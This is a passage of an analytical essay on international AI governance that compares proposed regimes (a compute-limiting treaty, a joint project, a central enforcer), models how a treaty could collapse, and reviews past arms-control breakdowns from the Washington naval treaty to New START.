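Governments have not created a global AI security regime, so no state depends on one yet. As of early December 2026, there were a few promises between the United States and China, two rival groups of countries, and a slow negotiation at the United Nations. None of these limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build.

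### Where things stood in December 2026

At a summit in Washington in September, President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match closely except that the White House writes of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents the channel was for or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet working and that senior officials still mostly contacted each other directly. Neither government seems to have announced its opening since then.

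Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions. VOA noted that this spoken understanding appeared in no written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) could report no details of them. On the same trip he had declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the understanding would not affect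 the race for AI supremacy. Three days before the meeting, the US government had moved to tighten its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

Countries were also taking sides. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from theft, smuggling and economic pressure. The partners were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. China had founded its own grouping in July, when 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and make AI safe and beneficial (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation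 Organization in Shanghai*). The founders announced no binding limits on AI development.

A UN conference on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with a decision to keep working on a possible accord until 2028. The conference decides by consensus, so any single country could block a stronger result, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. Governments in the Global South also see the risks of AI differently from the handful of countries that lead its development, for reasons Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discussed in an interview with Goldberg, *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*.

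The firmest deadlines for AI oversight are domestic. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that six American companies will have minimum standards of internal control by 31 January 2027. The companies also promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of December. These promises are to the US government alone and give other governments no way to check what happens inside American laboratories.

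### A treaty that limits development

The most detailed blueprint for a regime comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. Its staff think that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, would most likely lead to catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. They say the political will for it does not yet exist.

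The treaty works mainly by controlling compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Software is hard to track, but only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft points out that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Members would watch this supply chain and move every cluster of more than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own roughly that many.

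Inside those facilities, the rules depend on how many arithmetical operations a developer uses to train a model. Below 10²², nobody needs permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must hand over its code and data for inspection, and both American and Chinese inspectors on the site must approve the run. Above 10²⁴, training is forbidden. Developers have already passed this limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times as many. The treaty would still let people use existing models.

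Members would also have to ban some research that would defeat a treaty based on counting chips. Better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations, and methods that spread training over many small sites could hide it from inspectors.

A technical body would do the counting. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern by unanimous agreement. Any member could request a surprise inspection, and a member under suspicion would have five days to answer an inquiry. Members could punish a violator with sanctions and, if nothing else worked, with limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities where it was developing superintelligence.

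Members would rely on being able to see whether others were keeping to the limits and on having time to react if they weren't. In return, they would give up some useful AI, and their companies would lose money. The United States would also lose its lead, and inspectors might learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. Scher and colleagues concede all of these drawbacks and add that the arrangement would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think it would open fewer than the present course does.

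The loss of secrets may be the hardest for governments to accept. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness that would reassure a rival can also help it attack. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) cites their argument, but its model of an AI agreement treats monitoring as a use of resources and leaves out this danger.

Gan's model tests another treaty, Plan A of the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. In Gan's outline, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training takes place in audited clusters. Each side also opens its researchers' work to the other.

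The two plans would leave their members with very different AI systems if they failed. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. If their treaty broke down, a member that wanted superintelligence would still have the models that existed when the treaty began, but its human researchers would have to do much of the work to improve them, after years in which the treaty had restricted that work. A member that broke out of Plan A during the pause, by secretly or openly resuming AI development that the regime forbids, would already have systems as good as the best human scientists and could use them to build better ones. Plan A would therefore let members enjoy more of AI's benefits before it failed, but would probably also give them less time to respond when it did.

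### Why the collapse of a treaty would differ from the collapse of an empire

The peoples Posen described had to build a state while they worried about their neighbours. The members of a treaty would never have been ruled by a central authority, and they would still have their armies, intelligence services, borders and tax collectors when it ended. Several would also have nuclear weapons.

The treaty's technical body could count chips and pause a training run, but it would have no troops, so it also would not be a central authority in the way an imperial government is. Its members would have to punish violations, and the two strongest members would also be the two best placed to cheat. The Council acts only by unanimous agreement, so it could not condemn either of them against that member's own vote unless the final text barred an accused member from voting. The members would therefore have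 been in anarchy even while the regime worked. If it failed, they would lose the evidence each great power had about the other, and with it a reason for restraint in this one technology.

The regime would resemble an empire more closely for its smaller members, which would have no veto and no spy satellites of their own. The draft commits the United States and China to checking compliance through their own intelligence services, so each would still have a source of information if the technical body failed. A country such as Norway or Kenya would have to trust what the body or the two great powers told it. If the two powers fell out, it would be in much the same position as a small people whose imperial protector had gone, except that it would have its own army.

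### A joint project that holds chips and models in common

Scher and colleagues mention another proposal, a joint global project to develop AI so that nobody has to race. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set out a version in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). Their consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits.

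An early version of this idea dates from 1946, when a committee under Dean Acheson, then the American Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal considered how to control atomic energy. It concluded that inspectors could not make the world safe if nations went on running dangerous plants themselves. Peaceful and military work looked too much alike, and an inspector would have to prove what the owner intended. The committee proposed that an international agency own all the dangerous plants, so that any national one would be a violation whatever its purpose. Bernard Baruch took a version of this plan to the United Nations that June, adding that no state should be able to veto its own punishment. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. It wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, whereas Baruch proposed that the Americans give them up only once international controls were working.

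In Jervis's terms, a joint project makes dangerous AI work easy to tell from harmless work. Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors would have to decide whether a cluster is training a medical model or a stronger general one. Under a joint project, members would know that any large training run elsewhere was a breach, because only the project would have a legitimate reason for one.

A joint project would provide this clarity but make its members more dependent on one another than a treaty would. A treaty member would have chips on its own soil and engineers who know how to use them, even if inspectors were watching, while a member of a joint project would have a share in machines that may be in another country and a vote on what they do. If it quarrelled with its partners, it could lose access to the AI that ran its hospitals or designed its air defences. Governments might accept that risk with a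 partner they trusted, but they would find it harder with a rival, and the United States and China would both have to be members.

If such a project broke up, its members could easily share some of what it held. A trained model is a file, so every member could leave with a copy. The project's scientists would go home with what they had learned, much as the Yugoslav army's conscripts did. But the data centres would stay where they were, so the host country would start the new rivalry with the project's compute inside its borders, and the other members would know this in advance.

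### A central enforcer with force of its own

The most ambitious design gives the centre enough power to compel any member to obey. The United States proposed something like this for ordinary weapons in 1961, in the State Department pamphlet *Freedom from War*. States would disarm in three stages while a United Nations peace force grew. By the end, each state would have only the forces it needed to keep order at home, and none could challenge the UN force militarily.

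The enforcer of an AI security regime might not need many soldiers. If it alone could use the most powerful AI, it might be able to find a secret data centre, shut it down remotely and defend itself against any member that objected. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if some future invention made it easy to destroy civilisation, humanity might need far stronger global governance and preventive policing to survive. His argument was conditional, and he openly acknowledged the danger of tyranny.

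Members of such a regime would give up the ability to resist the enforcer and rely on it for their lives, as Hobbes's subjects rely on the sovereign. The comparison with an empire is strongest in this case, because members that had really disarmed would have to rebuild their armies from very little after the enforcer fell.

| | Treaty | Joint project | Central enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the strongest armies** | Members | Members | Enforcer |
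| **Who has the advanced chips and models** | Members, under inspection | Project | Enforcer |
| **What stops a violator** | Other members | Other members, and loss of access | Enforcer's own force |
| **What a member lacks the day after failure** | Reliable knowledge of what others are doing | That, and advanced AI of its own | Both, and an army fit to protect it |

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant wrote that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", crush the seeds of goodness in people and finally fall into anarchy. He preferred a world of separate states, even though he thought it was naturally a state of war. To keep the peace, he wanted a federation of free states that would renounce war without submitting to a common power that could coerce them. His federation is much closer to the treaty than to the enforcer,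 although MIRI's draft, unlike his federation, allows members to use force against a violator.

In Kant's warning, the despotism destroys people's capacity to govern themselves before it falls, so they face anarchy without the habits that might have made it bearable. An enforcer that had run the world's most advanced AI for thirty years might leave its members similarly unprepared, because few of their officials would ever have had to judge a rival's intentions or negotiate a limit on weapons.

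Kant expected decay because he assumed that a government weakens with distance, but one that could monitor every data centre on Earth might not. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government could be unusually durable because its people would have no freer country to compare it with. If he is right, the enforcer's members should worry more about being unable to remove it than about its collapse.

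Kenneth Waltz, the theorist who shaped modern realism, doubted that states would get that far peacefully. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that states will not hand power to a central agency unless it can protect them. The stronger those states are, and the more they threaten one another, the more power the agency needs to protect them. But the more power it has, the more its members will struggle to control it. He concluded that the prospect of world government would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war".

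Waltz was writing about the prospect of a world government, so on his view the fighting could start while states were still building it, before it had protected anybody. There has never been a world government to test this on, but the war between former allies over Mogadishu after Siad Barre fell shows the same logic on a small scale. Saideman's view that groups mainly compete for control of the government is Waltz's point applied inside a country.

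AI would probably intensify that struggle. A faction that captured the enforcer's AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else, whereas one that captured an ordinary capital would still have to defeat its rivals in the provinces. The same is partly true of a joint project, whose members would have reason to fight over who appoints its director. There would be less reason to capture MIRI's Council because the United States and China can each block it, though this unanimity requirement also makes the treaty weak against cheating by either country.

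### Failing by degrees

A regime could lose most of its value long before it formally ended, for example if one great power left while the others stayed. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, they think the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Members that stayed in a treaty after China or the United States had left would therefore gain very little time from their restraint.

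The remaining members would also be left with rules designed for two great powers. Under MIRI's draft, a great power would have to give a year's notice before withdrawing. After it left, developers could not get ordinary monitored training runs approved, because approval requires inspectors from both powers. The technical body could still authorise some specialised runs, such as those for narrow medical purposes. Unless other states had joined the Council, the remaining great power would be its only member and could rewrite the rule as it pleased. Smaller members would have to decide whether they still belonged to a global regime or had become one power's clients.

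Members might instead split into blocs, each with its own inspectors. The groupings that formed in 2026 suggest where a split might run. Protection would continue within each bloc but end between blocs, so the security dilemma would return among fewer, larger players. The blocs would also have unequal access to chip production. NVIDIA is American, and the countries that signed the November declaration with the United States include Japan and South Korea, which make much of the world's chip-making equipment and memory chips. But Taiwan, where TSMC has its main factories, and the Netherlands, where ASML builds its machines, did not sign. A bloc cut off from those two companies would have reason to expect its position to worsen.

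Inspection could also become a formality even if no member left. Governments might delay visas, limit inspectors to sites that the host had declared, or appoint officials who preferred not to find anything. It could also happen without bad faith, because the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls as algorithms improve. The technical body would have to keep lowering its limits, and either great power could veto a change. If one of them did so for long enough, inspectors could confirm that every member was obeying the rules while several came close to building what the treaty was meant to prevent.

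This last kind of failure is harder to see than the collapse of an empire, when almost everyone can tell that the police are gone. The United States and China, with their own intelligence, would probably learn first that the inspections meant little. They could then prepare while states that relied on the inspectors' reports still felt safe.

### A cascade among five members

The two-group game can show how a small weakening might bring down a whole regime. Here, restraint means obeying the limits on AI, and arming means a breakout. A party holds back if its trust in the other side is at least (2 − e)/3, where e is the expected penalty for arming.

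Suppose a treaty has five members, and each treats the other four as a single opponent. Member A puts the chance that the others will keep to the limits at 0.35, B at 0.45, C at 0.55, D at 0.65 and E at 0.75. If the penalty for a breakout is 2 and inspectors catch half of all violators, the expected penalty e is 1 and the threshold is about 0.33. All five estimates are above the threshold, so no member arms.

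Now suppose inspectors become slightly less effective and catch only 40 per cent of violators. The expected penalty falls to 0.8, and the threshold rises to 0.40. A's trust is 0.35, which is now below the threshold, so A arms. If each open defection lowers the remaining members' trust by 0.1, the rest arm too.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust at the start** | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
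| **After A arms** | armed | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| **After B arms** | armed | armed | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| **After C arms** | armed | armed | armed | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| **After D arms** | armed | armed | armed | armed | 0.35 |

E then arms as well, but only because four others have. It began with enough trust to hold back even without a treaty, since the threshold with no penalty is 2/3. Five states have now broken the treaty, and only one of them would have done so if no other state had armed first.

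The result depends heavily on how much each defection frightens the others. If trust fell by 0.07 each time instead of 0.1, A and B would arm and the other three would not. At 0.08, C would arm too, and the cascade would stop at D, whose trust would be 0.41. At 0.09, all five would arm. Nobody knows the real figure, and it would surely differ from one defection to the next. A breakout by a country with few chips might alarm hardly anyone, whereas one by the United States or China might destroy the others' trust at once.

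The cascade can also start without weaker inspection. If e stays at 1 but E, the most trusting member, leaves because a new government thinks it can profit from AI, A's trust falls to 0.25, below the threshold of 0.33, and A arms. B's trust has now fallen twice, to 0.25, so B arms, and C and D follow for the same reason. E acted from greed and the other four from fear, but all five breakouts would look much alike from outside. A secret breakout would delay the sequence until somebody discovered it, giving the cheating member a head start.

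Similarly, under the gains and losses that Gan's model assumes for each country, the United States and China can sustain a pause if monitoring is cheap enough, but a race is also a stable outcome. They could therefore end up racing even though both would prefer the pause.

A central enforcer would prevent the cascade while it lasted. If it added a guarantee worth 1 to a restrained party, as in the earlier game, the threshold at e = 0.8 would be only 0.10, and all five parties would hold back. But if the enforcer suddenly fell, the threshold would jump to 2/3. A, B, C and D would all be below it and arm at once, and E would follow. Members that had never needed to trust each other might also start with much less trust than these five.

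A treaty would be harder to restore than to keep. Once each member sees that the other four have armed, its trust is close to zero, and it will disarm only if the trust threshold for disarming is also zero. That requires an expected penalty of 2, twice the penalty that kept all five complying before the first one left. If the punishment for a violation were still 2, inspectors would have to be certain of catching every violator.

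## What did states do when earlier arms agreements broke down?

When earlier arms agreements broke down, governments usually gave months or years of warning, and most then needed years more to build what the agreement had forbidden. The five-member example leaves out building time, so each defection immediately sets off the next. Arms agreements are the closest precedents for an AI treaty because their members were sovereign states that kept their armies and had no authority above them.

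There are only a few breakdowns to learn from. The best known are those of the Washington naval treaty of 1922, the NPT in the case of North Korea, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and three treaties between Washington and Moscow: the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and New START. All six agreements put negotiated limits on weapons that governments greatly feared, but they are not a fair sample, since people forget breakdowns that cause no trouble. For example, START I expired in December 2009 and its successor, New START, took effect only in February 2011, but both sides carried on much as before in the 14 months between. The six also leave out limits that victors imposed on a loser, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles. Germany renounced those limits in March 1935 and invaded Poland four and a half years later.

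States rarely leave arms agreements. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed eight earlier agreements as precedents, six of them about weapons. No member has left the Biological Weapons Convention or the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, and only North Korea has left the NPT, which has about 190 members.

When a state leaves an arms agreement and an arms race follows, the exit may not be the cause, because a government that already plans to arm has a reason to leave first. What it was building before it left is usually the best clue to whether it had such plans.

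### Battleships after the Washington treaty

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop competing in capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). They abandoned their building programmes and, with a few exceptions, promised to begin no new capital ships for ten years. The United States and Britain would eventually be limited to 525,000 tons each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for any of them to attack another across the ocean. Many Japanese officers resented being limited to 60 per cent of the American tonnage.

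The Washington Naval Treaty was to last until the end of 1936, and longer unless a member gave two years' notice. UK Parliament's treaty record dates Japan's notice to 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. The American magazine Time reported that the whole world had long expected the notice, and that the commander of the US fleet had announced large fleet exercises the night before. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, which also limited smaller warships, had the same expiry date, and its members had agreed to meet in 1935 to replace it, according to the copy at the National Library of New Zealand. They met, but Japan walked out in January 1936 after the others refused its demand for naval equality.

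Britain, the United States and Japan began no capital ships between 1923 and 1936. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to do so. By the end of 1939 Britain had begun seven, the United States five and Japan two. But Japan's two were the *Yamato* and the *Musashi*, of about 64,000 tons each. Its naval staff had asked for designs in October 1934, two months before Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty.

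The treaty had required its members to tell each other the size of every new capital ship and the date they began building it. After it ended, they had to guess. In February 1938 the United States, Britain and France, which had signed a looser treaty among themselves, asked Japan to confirm that it was building nothing above 35,000 tons. Japan refused, and in June the three countries raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was in fact building ships larger than that.

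The rivalry was well under way before Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931, and its shipbuilding plans grew from 39 warships in 1931 to 48 in 1934 and more than 60 in 1937, so it was already building faster while the limits applied. The United States was too. It had let its navy fall well below its treaty allowance, and in March 1934 Congress authorised building up to the full amount. This complied with the treaty, but it meant that Japan would face the full American advantage, part of which had existed only on paper. The end of the treaty allowed a battleship race between states that already distrusted each other.

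Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, almost five years after the Washington Naval Treaty ended. The immediate reason was the American oil embargo of that summer, which followed Japan's advance into southern Indochina. But Japan also had reason to act before its navy fell further behind. Congress had authorised a 70 per cent expansion of the US Navy in July 1940, and Japanese planners estimated that their fleet would fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in 1941 to 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. The treaty Japan had abandoned would have limited American building so that Japan kept 60 per cent of US strength in capital ships.

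### North Korea's two withdrawals

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, promising not to build nuclear weapons. In 1992 it admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, who soon concluded that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. After they asked to examine two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave the required three months' notice in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

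The danger of war was greatest while North Korea was still a member. In May 1994 it began to unload about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, which together held enough plutonium for about five bombs. The Clinton administration considered bombing the site, but feared a war in which North Korean artillery would shell Seoul. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and his visit led to a deal. North Korea froze its plutonium facilities in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and the rods stayed at Yongbyon under seal.

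The bargain lasted until late 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993. Finke notes that North Korea blamed American hostility and an IAEA resolution, and that many treaty members don't recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

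North Korea began working on a bomb long before the freeze, so its breakdown can't have caused that work. But the freeze kept the plutonium in the country's fuel rods out of weapons for eight years. Once the inspectors had gone, North Korea could extract it within months because the rods, unlike the Soviet warheads in Ukraine, had never been removed.

Nobody attacked North Korea in 2003. Seoul was as exposed as before, and the United States was about to invade Iraq. South Korea and Japan could each have built nuclear weapons, but they continued to rely on American protection. In the two-group game, this kind of guarantee lets a party hold back even when it trusts its neighbour very little.

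### Iran after the American exit

The 2015 deal between Iran and six powers was a set of political commitments, not a treaty. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium, cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds, agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent and accepted close inspection. It stored the surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them. In return, the six powers lifted many of their sanctions.

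American officials measured the effect by how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. (Building the bomb itself would take longer.)

| | American estimate |
|---|---|
| **Before the deal** | Two to three months |
| **While Iran kept to it** | About a year |
| **January 2021** | Three to four months |
| **July 2024** | One to two weeks |
| **May 2025** | Probably less than a week |

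President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored sanctions over the next six months. The deal had no notice period, though he had been threatening to leave since 2017. Iran kept to the limits for a year, hoping that European governments would make up for the lost trade, and then exceeded them in announced steps about two months apart. It began enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021, weeks after the assassination of its leading nuclear scientist, and to 60 per cent that April, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant. Iran blamed Israel for both attacks.

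Iran could use each step as a bargaining chip and perhaps as insurance, but each also made an attack seem more urgent to Israel. Of all the breakdowns, this one looks most like a security dilemma, at least if Iran did not intend to build a bomb. American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that it was not building one.

Israel and then the United States attacked Iran seven years after the United States left the nuclear deal, to which Israel had never been party. The IAEA director general's report of November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), gives the order of events. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA pulled out its inspectors for their safety,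 and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in September, but Iran cancelled them in November.

These preventive strikes removed much of what Israel feared. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), they destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but inspectors have still not seen one at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. The strikes also left the outside world unable to monitor what remained. Before then, inspectors had been at Iranian sites almost daily. Now, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, they cannot say where 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent are, or in what state. The IAEA estimates that about 42 kilograms would be enough for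 one bomb if enriched further, so the missing stock would be enough for ten.

Iran accuses Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' authority as cover for the attacks. The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings. A government that believes inspections helped the bombers has a reason to keep inspectors out, whether or not it is right. Coe and Vaynman describe this danger.

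A second war began on 28 February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that, like the first, it included strikes on nuclear sites. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. By November, according to Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, the war had settled into rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz. Iran may yet follow North Korea in leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*, a senior lawmaker says that members have drafted withdrawal bills and will pass one quickly if the state decides to leave.

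The breakdown of the deal seems to have caused Iran's renewed enrichment. Iran's quarrel with Israel and the United States is decades old, and it had enriched to 20 per cent before the deal, but inspectors found that it kept to the main limits until the United States withdrew and for a year afterwards. Opponents of the deal reply that many of its limits would have lapsed between 2025 and 2031 anyway, leaving a wealthier Iran free to resume this enrichment. That is a fair objection to the deal's terms, though Iran would then have expanded its programme later and with inspectors in the country.

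### Three treaties between Washington and Moscow

Under the ABM Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up almost all defences against long-range missiles, so neither could hope to strike first and stop the retaliation. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001. Finke quotes him as saying that the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". Putin called the withdrawal a mistake. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared itself free of START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never taken effect.

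Three weeks before the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, the American and Russian presidents signed a treaty to cut their deployed strategic warheads to 2,200 or fewer each, and both arsenals went on shrinking. The United States installed its first new interceptors in 2004 and had 44 by the end of 2017. In March 2018, nearly 16 years after the American exit, Putin unveiled several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo, and called them Russia's answer to it. He had an obvious interest in blaming Washington, but one would expect a government that feared missile defences to build weapons that get round them.

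The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, nearly 2,700 in total. To check this, inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical, which they did by measuring neutrons (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

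Arming began before the United States left the INF Treaty. American officials said in 2014 that Russia had tested a cruise missile the treaty banned. Russia denied any breach, but began to deploy the missile a few years later. The Americans also worried about China, which had never joined and had many such missiles. The United States gave notice in February 2019, left on 2 August and tested its own cruise missile 16 days later. Deployment was slower. Russia promised not to station such missiles in regions where the United States had none, but withdrew the promise in 2025, after the United States took a launcher to the Philippines for an exercise in 2024. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV*, a draft withdrawal clause for an AI treaty, cites the INF Treaty in a note as a permanent treaty that exits made ineffective.

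New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, a date both sides had known for five years. Congress had planned for the expiry by giving the Pentagon $62 million in July 2025 to convert submarine tubes so that they could take more missiles, and barring it from committing the money before March 2026.

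Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in their arms-control podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while Washington and Moscow discussed a successor. The six months passed without one. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("how the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") reported in August that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two governments were not talking.

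On 20 October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the situation extremely dangerous, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* ("Russia warns of a dangerous gap"). Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen in November, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that their declaration included no timetable and no plan for arms-control talks. China has always refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the other two countries' at more than 5,000 each.

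Both sides could exceed the old limits without building anything, because many of their missiles carry fewer warheads than they can hold. The Federation of American Scientists has estimated that each side could roughly double its deployed force by loading spare warheads. Neither can easily prove that it hasn't started loading them, since the inspections and data exchanges have stopped.

Some other nuclear developments in 2026 have little to do with New START. The Vietnamese site Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026) relays an NBC report of a Pentagon plan to put more weight on short-range tactical weapons, which New START never limited. France, which never joined the treaty, announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. The war in Ukraine and China's build-up had undermined the treaty before it expired, so its end is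 better seen as a result of these rivalries than as their cause.

### Why most of the breakdowns were slow

| | Warning | Who moved first | When arming followed | Attack on a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington treaty** | Two years | Japan gave notice | New battleships from the first day | By Japan, nearly five years after expiry |
| **NPT, North Korea** | Three months in 1993, one day in 2003 | North Korea | Plutonium within months, a test in under four years | None |
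| **Iran deal** | No formal notice | United States left | After 14 months | By Israel and the United States, after seven years |
| **ABM Treaty** | Six months | United States left | American interceptors after two years | None |
| **INF Treaty** | Six months | Russia, by the American account | Before the exit | None |
| **New START** | Fixed expiry date | Russia suspended its part | Unknown in December 2026 | None |

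In the five-member example, most members arm because another has done so. Iran comes closest to that pattern, since it resumed forbidden work only after a partner had left the agreement. Japan, North Korea and the United States left agreements for their own reasons, and no state followed North Korea out of the NPT. These cases offer little evidence of a cascade, but they are also weak evidence against one, because four of the six limits bound only two rivals or, in effect, one state, and the NPT's other members could rely on alliances.

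The quiet years after the United States left the ABM Treaty suggest that leaving an agreement does less harm when relations are tolerable. Washington and Moscow were then cooperating against terrorism and cutting their arsenals. But each also had enough nuclear weapons to retaliate whatever the other built, which could explain the calm equally well. Six cases, three of them between the same two states, are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

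The pace of arming is easier to explain, because it depended on what members had kept. Battleships take years to build, and the three great navies had scrapped the ships the treaty banned. North Korea still had its fuel rods and Iran its stored centrifuges when the limits ended, just as the United States and Russia still have spare warheads now. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, members would keep their chips under inspection and continue using existing AI models, so their position would be closer to North Korea's than to Japan's.

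Advance notice would probably also be less useful with AI. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, write that AI differs from nuclear weapons because private companies lead its development, its products are digital, and it can change substantially during negotiations. Japan's rivals could use two years' notice to design ships because they already knew roughly what threat they would face. A government given the same notice about AI could not be sure what it would face when the notice period ended.

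## If one former member restarted AI development, how long would the others have to respond?

Posen's windows depended on how fast the successor states could form governments and armies. Former members of an AI regime would already have both, so their windows would depend on how fast each could rebuild an AI programme. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how much time a country would have to respond to a rival that broke a pause. That time depends partly on what the rival could accumulate during the pause.

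### What a pause leaves waiting

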